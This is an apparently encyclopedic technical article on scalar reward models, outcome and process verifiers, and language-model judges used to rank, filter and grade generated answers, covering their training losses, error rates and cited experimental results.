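# Scalar reward models and learned verifiers for scoring language model outputs

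## What a scoring model does and the errors it can make

A scalar scorer is a trained model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. A large language model can easily write many answers to the same question, so developers use scorers to tell the good ones from the bad. The language model that writes the answers is the *generator*, each answer it produces for a given prompt is a *candidate*, and the number is the candidate's *score*. A *reward model* is a scorer that learns mostly from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score predicts which answer people will prefer. A *verifier* checks whether an answer is correct. Developers either train it on answers marked right and wrong or prompt a general language model to check answers.

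In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model built on the open model Qwen3-32B scored answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" scored lower, though both are correct. "Rome, GA", a town in the American state of Georgia, also scored lower. The ordering is sensible enough, but a single score does not show whether an answer lost points for padding or for error.

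### Why exact checkers and human graders are not enough

Some tasks come with an exact checker. The proof assistant Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof, unit tests run a program and compare its output with the expected output, and a short script can compare a model's answer to an exam question with the known answer. Many other tasks have no such checker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave generators up to 10,000 attempts at problems from five collections. Three collections had automatic checkers (formal proofs, programming contests, repairs to real software), while the two collections of maths word problems had none. A test set of word problems includes the answers, but a user with a new problem has no answer to compare with.

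In mathematics, formal proof could avoid some of a scoring model's errors, but *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not relying on it. The paper reports running a Google DeepMind system on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only a tiny part of the research literature existed in Lean at the time, so a generator had few known results to build on. An expert also still has to confirm that the formal statement means what Erdős meant.

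Exact checkers also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software-repair problems had test suites that gave different verdicts on the same code from one run to the next. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems failed solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. Answer-matching scripts err in the same direction, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, showed for three popular ones: when a script passed an answer it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the scripts failed 14% of correct answers, because a rule that expects "3 hours" does not recognise "180 minutes". On general science questions one of the scripts recognised only 47% of the correct answers. A trained verifier copes better with such variety. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct,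 and a trained verifier agreed on 78.7% of them against 22.2% for a rule-based script. (The yardstick there is another model's opinion, so the figures measure agreement and not truth.)

People can grade almost anything, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on paid professional work, experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. That is too slow for grading a hundred candidates per prompt.

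### Ranking, filtering and grading

Ranking is the oldest of the three uses. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator from OpenAI's GPT-3 family write 100 solutions to each school-level problem. A verifier then estimated each solution's probability of being correct, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. This improved on a single answer from the same generator by about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. Only the order of the scores within one prompt matters for ranking, so adding the same amount to every candidate's score would not change which solution is returned.

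In December 2025, the Google DeepMind system in the Erdős project attempted 700 problems then listed as open. The project filtered the responses with the system's built-in verifier, a language model that checks arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, which passed 212 as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could settle 200 of these, and found 63 correct and 137 fundamentally flawed. Although more than two thirds of those 200 were wrong, the filter was still useful because the team could not have read all 700 responses. The team could not learn how many correct solutions the verifier rejected, since that would have meant reading the rejected responses.

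A scorer used for grading marks a model's answers on a test set, as an examiner would, and the output of interest is the model's overall mark. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, splits each task into pass-or-fail criteria, which an AI system checks. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human experts 96.2% of the time, while the experts matched one another 99.8% of the time. The grading model trained for *GDPval* agreed with experts in 66% of comparisons, but the experts agreed among themselves in only 71%. *MKA*'s criteria concern things like computed values and required fields, whereas *GDPval*'s graders judge which of two pieces of work is better, and competent people differ on that.

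### Counting the errors

To turn a score into a decision, a pipeline accepts candidates that score above a *threshold* and rejects the rest. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the pipeline accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A perfect scorer has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, 300 of them correct, and a scorer has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The scorer accepts 270 of the 300 correct candidates and 70 of the 700 wrong ones.

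| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Rejected | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 270 out of 340, or 79%. Many readers expect 90%, since the scorer handles nine in ten of each kind properly. The difference comes from the wrong candidates being more numerous to begin with, so that a tenth of them is a sizeable pile. Writing π for the *base accuracy*, the share of the generator's candidates that are correct (0.3 here), the general rule is

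$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before scoring, the odds that a candidate is correct are 300 to 700. Acceptance multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 9, giving 2,700 to 700, which is again a probability of 79%.

Precision therefore depends on both the scorer and the generator. If the same scorer is given harder problems, on which only 50 candidates in 1,000 are correct, it accepts 45 correct candidates and 95 wrong ones, and precision drops to 32%. The proportion in the Erdős project was almost the same, with 63 correct solutions out of 200. Nobody knows that verifier's TPR and FPR, but the 137 flawed solutions don't by themselves show that it is a bad verifier, because few candidate answers to open problems are correct.

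*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports on a verifier for solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. With a threshold set on separate solutions known to be valid, the verifier rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones, for a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 22%. In the 1,000-candidate example, a scorer with these rates would accept 288 correct answers and about 157 wrong ones. Its precision would be 65%, lower than with the earlier rates of 0.9 and 0.1, although it would miss fewer correct answers. The same experiment shows why a TPR is uninformative without an FPR. Setting a threshold the same way for a plain vote among 16 judgments put it so high that the vote could never reject anything, so its TPR and FPR were both 100%. Moving a threshold nearly always improves one rate and worsens the other, and the ROC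 curve plots this tradeoff.

How good a given pair of rates is depends on what the scorer is used for. Someone who estimates the generator's accuracy from the share of candidates the example scorer accepts would get 34%, when the true figure is 30%. The error is this small because the 30 correct answers wrongly rejected partly offset the 70 wrong ones accepted. In a filter, the two kinds of error don't offset each other, since the user receives the 70 wrong answers and never sees the 30 right ones.

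*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as the scorer's precision minus the generator's accuracy. In the example, that is 79 minus 30, or 49 percentage points. A pipeline that draws candidates until the scorer accepts one will return a correct answer 79% of the time, and allowing more candidates does not raise that figure. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. It predicted the observed improvement, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

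A scorer can pick a correct answer only if the generator has written one. *Coverage*, also called pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being correct, ten candidates give a coverage of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Coverage on real problem sets is usually lower than the average solve rate would suggest, because some problems are far harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, coverage at ten attempts would be 96%. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and further attempts at those rarely help.

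### The preferred answer and the correct answer

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes reward models, which score how good a whole answer is, from verifiers of complete answers, which score whether the answer ends up correct. The two judgments often agree because people generally prefer to be told the truth, but truth is only one of the things they respond to, and perhaps not a large one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered annotators' overall scores. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller weights. A reward model that reproduced such scores perfectly would still treat an invented fact as a fairly minor fault.

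Presentation also strongly affects scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured an 89.5% preference for structured responses among reward models and language models used as evaluators. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models on pairs of chat answers in which one was factually better. The models picked the better answer in 73 to 83% of the ordinary pairs but only 20 to 35% of the hard pairs, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy that far below chance implies that the models reward some feature that goes with the wrong answers in those pairs, and Peng and colleagues suspect style and length. When they supplemented one of the six models with separate checks for facts and for compliance with instructions, its accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 35% to 60%.

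Developers still use reward models to judge correctness, partly because little else is readily available. Anyone with an opinion can provide a preference label for any prompt, but a correctness label requires someone who knows the answer. Lambert describes verifiers trained on outcomes as a niche, with less support in open-source tools. Reward models that do well on public leaderboards, by contrast, are easy to download. For their maths word problems, Brown and colleagues used ArmoRM, a general reward model with a high score on the reasoning part of a leaderboard. Its choices stopped improving after about 100 candidates, while coverage kept rising.

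The definition of "correct" also matters, because a verifier can't learn a finer one than its labels contain. Cobbe and colleagues marked a training solution as correct if its final number was right, so solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning also counted. In the Erdős project, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, and only the other 13 were useful.

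### A short history

Learning from preferences came first. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short stretches of play, and by 2019 researchers were applying the idea to language models. In 2020 Nichols and colleagues ranked sampled story continuations with a model trained on crowd workers' preferences. A year later Cobbe and colleagues and, independently, Shen and colleagues applied ranking to maths problems, training their models on whether solutions were correct. Meanwhile, reward models became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. A 2022 paper named outcome reward models and compared them with process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and *Let's Verify Step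 by Step* continued the comparison in 2023. That year researchers also began prompting general language models to act as judges, and soon afterwards training them for it. In August 2025 *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) catalogued some forty designs, from hand-written rules to reasoning models that work through a solution at length before giving a verdict.

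## How scalar scorers are trained

Most scalar scorers begin as ordinary language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each token computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. Its output layer turns the hidden state into one number, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the likeliest to come next. To make a scorer, developers usually remove this layer and put a *linear head* in its place. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

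$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the candidate, $h$ the hidden state at the candidate's last token, and $r$ the score. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The head uses the last token's hidden state because it is the only one computed from the whole candidate. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the hidden state has 2,048 entries, so the head adds 2,049 parameters to the model's about 1.7 billion. A new scorer therefore gets almost all of its ability with language and arithmetic from the model it started as.

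Cobbe and colleagues kept the language model's output layer instead of replacing it. They reserved one token in the vocabulary for the verdict and added two parameters to scale and shift that token's logit. The other logits still predicted text, so they could train the verifier on text and verdicts together. This verifier chose better solutions than one trained on verdicts alone.

Once the architecture is set, developers collect labelled answers and choose a *loss*, a formula whose value is large when the scores disagree with the labels. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The choice of loss determines whether scores for different prompts are comparable.

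### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference label records that, for a prompt $x$, someone chose the answer $y^+$ over the answer $y^-$. Nobody supplies a number, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a strength of $e^{r}$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison proportional to strength:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

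Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r(x,y^+)}$ gives the second. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the *sigmoid*, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of many probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising, which leaves this loss for one pair:

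$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference of 1 gives this choice a 73% probability under the model, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Pairs that the scorer orders wrongly, or correctly by a small margin, influence training most. The slope of the loss is 0.73 for a pair that is wrong by one point, 0.27 for one that is right by one point, and less than 0.01 for one that is right by five.

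Now raise both scores by 5, to 7 and 6. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 73% and the loss still 0.31. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Writing it as $c(x)$,

$$\big(r(x,y^+)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove the corresponding result for an idealised case with unlimited data. The scores that minimise the loss equal the logarithm of how often an answer is chosen relative to how often it is rejected, plus a function $c(x)$ of the prompt that the loss does not determine. Pukdee et al. require the average score to be zero, but this fixes only one number for the whole dataset and leaves the offset between any two prompts undetermined.

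Such scores can rank answers to one prompt, but they do not support a single threshold across prompts. Suppose a scorer gives 2 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong answer for one prompt, and 7 and 6 for another. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but any threshold low enough to accept the first prompt's right answer also accepts the second prompt's wrong answer. In a real network, the offsets between prompts are not random, because the same parameters score every prompt. They may even follow something useful, such as the difficulty of the question, but the loss does not require this. A pipeline can cancel the offset by subtracting the average score of all candidates for the same prompt, but if every candidate is wrong, the highest-scoring one will still come out above average.

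The way developers collect preference pairs can also make scores relative. Developers often draw $N$ candidates for a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee and colleagues derive the target score that a scorer learns from such data when the rejected answer is an independent draw. If each single answer is rare, the target is roughly $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant, where $F$ is the share of possible answers to that prompt that are no better than this one. The target depends on an answer's rank among answers to the same prompt, so the best answer to a hopeless question has the same target as the best answer to an easy one, apart from the free constant. The scale also depends on $N$. For the same set of answers, the median answer should score about 2.1 points below the best when $N$ is 4 and about 4.9 points below when $N$ is 8. A two-point gap in one reward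 model therefore can't be compared with a two-point gap in another.

Wider gaps make each comparison more informative, but a large $N$ also concentrates the chosen answers near the top and leaves few comparisons among middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating candidates is the bottleneck.

Preference pairs are cheap enough to collect in bulk. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models released in 2025, was trained on 26 million pairs that human annotators and language models curated together. Training on more pairs lets a scorer rank a wider range of answers. It doesn't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores without changing the training loss, because each pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

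### Outcome verifiers

An outcome verifier learns from answers that carry a label of their own, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The sigmoid turns the score $r$ into a probability $p = \sigma(r)$, and the usual loss is the *cross-entropy*:

$$L = -\big[\,z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $z$ is the label. For a correct answer only the first term counts, and the loss falls as $p$ approaches 1. For a wrong answer only the second counts, and the loss falls as $p$ approaches 0. Each score now has a fixed target, so shifting both scores changes the loss. The table gives both losses for one right and one wrong answer, with the cross-entropy summed over the two.

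| Score of right answer | Score of wrong answer | Bradley–Terry loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.31 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

When a scorer is trained with cross-entropy, a score of 0 means a predicted 50% chance that the output is correct, whatever the prompt, so a threshold at 0 is meaningful. The reliability of these probabilities depends on how well the scorer is calibrated.

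For the original design, Cobbe and colleagues assembled GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with about 7,500 for training. They trained a generator on these for two passes, because with more passes its solutions became too similar to one another. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they trained a separate model for one pass on these solutions and their correctness labels. Their default loss was the squared difference between prediction and label. Using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference, and both losses remove the free constant from the score.

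Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict after every token whether a solution would succeed. This is harder than predicting only at the end, since the first few words seldom reveal the outcome, and the verifier learned more slowly at first. It eventually outperformed a verifier that predicted only once, which soon began to overfit. They suspect that the extra predictions push the model to judge the reasoning along the way, whereas it can make a single prediction by memorising the right answer.

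With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which is about thirty times larger than either. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took the success of small verifiers as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues.

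Accuracy rose with the number of candidates per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. Each additional candidate might be correct, but it might also be a wrong solution that the verifier rates very highly, which a system that selects the top-scoring candidate would then return.

Labels of right and wrong do not remove the free constant unless the loss uses them one answer at a time. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, label each candidate by its final answer, but their loss compares every correct candidate with every wrong candidate for the same problem:

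$$L = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \log\big(1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\big)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong candidates. Each term is the Bradley–Terry loss under another spelling, so the constant is free again. Problems on which all the candidates are right, or all are wrong, contain no pairs and drop out of training. This is a reasonable choice for a scorer that only has to pick the best of several candidates, but a poor one for a scorer that has to reject bad answers one by one.

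### Process reward models and their labels

An outcome label carries little information about a long solution. If the only error is in step 9 of 12, the whole solution is labeled wrong, and the scorer needs many such examples to learn where the error was. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step and learns from step labels, often with the same cross-entropy loss summed over the steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used paid annotators to supply these labels. They read solutions by a model based on GPT-4 and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the final answer but no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. After an early phase, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels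 on 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions were chosen because they reached a wrong answer but the current PRM rated them highly, which meant that each contained at least one mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation of the project, selecting solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

On 500 problems from the MATH collection, choosing the candidate with the highest process reward model (PRM) score out of 1,860 gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

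As Lightman and colleagues point out, this comparison has a weakness because the two scorers were trained on different solutions. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the annotators, and small scorers were trained on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large PRM came second, ahead of labels from checking the final answer. The gap between the last two shows how much harm is done by solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since an answer check accepts them and the PRM often rejects them. An earlier comparison on school-level problems had found little difference between outcome and step labels, perhaps because its step-labelled dataset was small.

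Human step labels are expensive, and in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with computed labels. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after the step, have a language model finish it several times, and check the final answers with a script. Each completion is called a *rollout*, and estimating a quantity from random samples is called *Monte Carlo* estimation. The step's *soft label* is the share of rollouts that are correct, and its *hard label* is 1 if any rollout is correct and 0 otherwise.

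If a £40 coat is reduced by 25% and then by a further 10% of the reduced price, it costs £27. A solution that opens with "the discounts add up to 35%" is already wrong, and most rollouts from there will end at £26. If one rollout in eight corrects the mistake, the soft label is 0.125, which is about right, but the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when comparing labels with human judgments on 160 steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts per step and became less accurate with more rollouts, whereas soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Scorers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues used hard labels with eight rollouts because hard labels fitted standard training software.

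The resulting PRM reached 47.0% on MATH problems when choosing among 256 candidates from the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 45.3% for an outcome verifier and 45.4% for majority voting. Its advantage was larger for some other generators. The PRM also beat one trained on the human labels of PRM800K, probably more because of differences in the training solutions than in the labels. The human annotators had marked GPT-4's solutions, while the test used solutions from weaker open models. The automatic dataset was also four times as large. Like Cobbe and colleagues, Wang and colleagues saw results worsen as they added candidates, but only with small scorers of 7 billion parameters. With 70 billion parameters, results kept improving.

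Running rollouts after every step takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this computation with a binary search for the first error. It starts rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If none succeeds, the error is very likely in the first half; otherwise, the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution takes four rounds of rollouts instead of 16. V and colleagues describe a method that needs no rollouts. An outcome verifier rates a solution as it grows, and a sharp drop in its confidence marks a step as bad.

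Because automatic labels are noisy, developers filter them. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models improved such labels in 2025 through *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution for training only if the rollouts and a language model that reads the steps agree on where the error is. As a rough illustration, if two methods each label about 86% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 76% of steps, and 97% of those shared labels are correct. Real methods tend to fail on the same difficult steps, so the true gain is smaller, and the filter probably discards the steps from which a scorer would learn most. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM has since become a common baseline, and both Gan and colleagues (2026) and Li and Zhu (2026) compare their scorers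 with it.

Some steps are hard to label by any method. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before they answer, using step labels from a language model. Human checkers agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 solutions. An audit with frontier models measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful.

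Labels based on formal proof are more reliable but can still be wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line of Lean and labels the step according to whether Lean accepts that line. In one proof, a step used the true fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$ but was labeled incorrect because the Lean line named the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept. Definitions of an error also differ. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. A verifier that follows the stricter rule will therefore flag some steps too early by the benchmark's standard. *LeanPRM* suggests that this explains most of its shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

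### From step scores to one score

To rank whole solutions, a pipeline has to combine the step scores into one number. It can take the lowest score, multiply all the scores, or use only the last one. These rules can rank solutions differently, as two solutions to the coat problem show. The first takes £10 off £40, then £3 off £30, and gets £27. The second adds the discounts and takes 35% off £40. The step scores are invented for the example.

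| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £27 (correct) | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| £26 (wrong) | 0.75, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Only the minimum picks the correct solution here. The product penalises the correct solution for having four steps instead of two. The wrong solution's last step scores well because it correctly calculates 35% off £40 as £26; the mistake came earlier. But the minimum doesn't account for how many steps are doubtful. It ranks a solution with four steps at 0.70 above one with a single step at 0.65 and the rest near 1, although the first is much more likely to contain an error.

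The best rule for combining step scores depends partly on what the step labels mean. If a score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is why Lightman and colleagues chose it. If the labels come from rollouts, a score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Each score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. In theory, the last score is the natural choice for these labels, because the solution is complete by then and the score amounts to an outcome verifier's. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used the minimum, which keeps the evidence from the intermediate steps.

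In an example from their paper, a Hungarian school exam asked for the 13th term of a sequence, which is −18. An outcome verifier gave 0.73 to a solution that reached −18 and 0.84 to one that reached −8, so it would have chosen the wrong one. The PRM gave 0.53 to the wrong solution's second step, which added six terms incorrectly, and 0.38 to that solution's last step. It gave 0.93 to the correct solution's last step, so either the minimum score or the last step's score would have identified the wrong solution.

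Whether the step scores were combined by taking their product or their minimum made little difference in the one direct comparison that Lightman and colleagues report. When neutral steps counted as good, the product gave 78.2% correct and the minimum 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as bad, the product gave 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%.

Both rules assume that a solution never recovers from an error. That suited the short solutions of 2023, but current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, and a low score in the middle of such a solution should not count against the final answer. PRM800K offers little help with these cases, as its labels mostly stop at the first error. Gan and colleagues have their PRM estimate two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, the chance that step $t$ breaks reasoning that was sound until then, and $\beta_t$, the chance that it repairs reasoning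 that was not. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose one step of a solution adds the two discounts, which lowers $g$ to 0.2, and the next step states that the second discount applies to the reduced price. If that step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, $g$ rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.91. The minimum over the steps would still be 0.2. The formula also lets the scorer learn from both step labels and final-answer labels, since a label on the final answer constrains the last $g$ and, through it, the estimates for every earlier step. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. Their scorer improved on the Qwen PRM by 5.6% on average when it guided a search through partial solutions.

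### Scorers that read hidden states

The scorers described so far read a candidate as text, which repeats some of the processing the generator did while writing it. When the scorer is a large model, this second reading can take up a major part of the total compute. Li and Zhu's HSRM (*hidden-state reward model*) uses the generator's hidden states instead. It takes the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, reduces it to 256 numbers, passes the sequence through a two-layer network, averages the result and applies a linear head. The whole scorer has about 2 million parameters.

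Li and Zhu trained HSRM on 64 candidates per problem and tested it on choosing among eight. It matched or beat a text-reading scorer of 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and problem set. It came close to the Qwen PRM, which has about 3,500 times as many parameters, on school-level problems, but the Qwen PRM was better on harder sets, especially the American competition AIME. The input matters more than the design of the network. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, HSRM picked a correct answer to 86.3% of school-level problems, compared with 82.2% for a text reader of similar size. Within a single problem, HSRM ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 52% for the text reader, which is barely better than chance. The test is somewhat unfair to text because such a small text reader has to learn language from scratch, but adding the text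 to the hidden states did not help either.

With reasoning models, it matters which part of the output the scorer reads. When Qwen3-4B thought at length before answering, a version of HSRM that read the entire process ranked right candidates above wrong ones 67% of the time, compared with 88% for a version that read only the final answer section. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of the deliberation reflect hypotheses the model later abandons.

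This kind of scorer requires access to the generator's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also learns from one generator's hidden states, so a new generator needs a new scorer. Training one requires little data, since 25 problems were enough to reach 83.4% on the school-level set, compared with 86.2% for 500 problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

### Scoring several candidates together

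A scorer that scores each candidate separately can't account for agreement between candidates. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a verifier that takes as input the hidden states of all the candidates' final answers at once. A single layer compares these states within and across candidates, the verifier adds the share of candidates that reached the same answer, and a linear head trained by cross-entropy produces a probability for each candidate. The same answer can therefore score differently depending on the other candidates in its batch.

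The joint verifier chose correctly on 58.7% of problems from AMC12, a competition for American school students, when given 64 candidates per problem from a generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The Qwen PRM, the best scorer of single candidates, reached 55.2%. To find the source of the gain, Kim and colleagues trained the same network on one candidate at a time, and it predicted which answers were correct no better than a much simpler reader of hidden states. The advantage therefore comes from comparing candidates. Answer matching can go wrong, but the verifier lost little accuracy to bad matching if it had trained with it. On a set of olympiad problems, accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.6% when a coin flip decided which answers counted as the same.

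The joint verifier scores 16 candidates in about 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads all 16 and writes out its choice needs about 130 seconds. The verifier is therefore fast enough to run while the generator is still working. Kim and colleagues elicit provisional answers during generation and stop all the candidates as soon as one answer scores above a threshold. The threshold is the same for every problem, so the rule would not work with a scorer whose scores can shift by an arbitrary constant for each prompt. On MATH problems, early stopping with the joint verifier reached the best accuracy of the single-candidate scorers with less than half as many tokens. Like HSRM, the joint verifier needs access to the generator. Its advantage is consistent only with about 16 or more candidates, and its computation grows with the square of the number of candidates.

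## Language models that judge in text

A linear head has to produce its score in a single step, without working anything out first. A *generative verifier*, often called a judge, is a language model that keeps its output layer and gives its verdict in words. It can redo a calculation or go through a list of requirements before it decides, and anyone can make one by prompting a general model. Pipelines rank and filter by numbers, so they have to turn the judge's text into a score, and some ways of doing this lose much of what the judge worked out.

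### From a verdict to a number

In the cheapest method, the judge writes nothing. The prompt contains the question and the candidate and ends by asking whether the answer is correct. The pipeline reads the logits of the tokens "yes" and "no" and converts them into a probability:

$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}} = \sigma(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})$$

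In most language models each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum. The score is therefore the same kind of quantity as a linear head's, except that its weights come from learning to predict text. Both take one *forward pass*, a single run of the whole text through the network. GenRM, a generative verifier that Zhang and colleagues described in 2024, takes its score from the probability of a verdict token. The scale is continuous, so ties come only from rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so two similar candidates can get identical scores.

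Judges generally do better if they reason in writing first, but the reasoning makes the probability of the verdict less useful as a score. Suppose a judge checks the £26 answer to the coat problem and writes that the second discount applies to the reduced price, so the coat costs £27. The verdict is then almost certain to be "no". A candidate that the judge only narrowly decided against would get nearly the same score, because the written reasoning has already settled the verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe this as a collapse of the probabilities. Writing is also slow, because each token needs its own forward pass, so a judgment of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 passes in sequence.

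The judge can also write a grade, such as an integer from 0 to 10. That allows eleven values, but judges rarely use them evenly. If a judge gives a 9 to 30% of candidates, an 8 to 50% and a 7 to the rest, two random candidates tie 38% of the time, and about five candidates out of sixteen share the top grade. Allowing decimals adds values to the scale but not necessarily information. When the judge grades without reasoning, the pipeline can instead average the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities, so a judge split evenly between 8 and 9 gives 8.5. This breaks most ties without another call to the judge.

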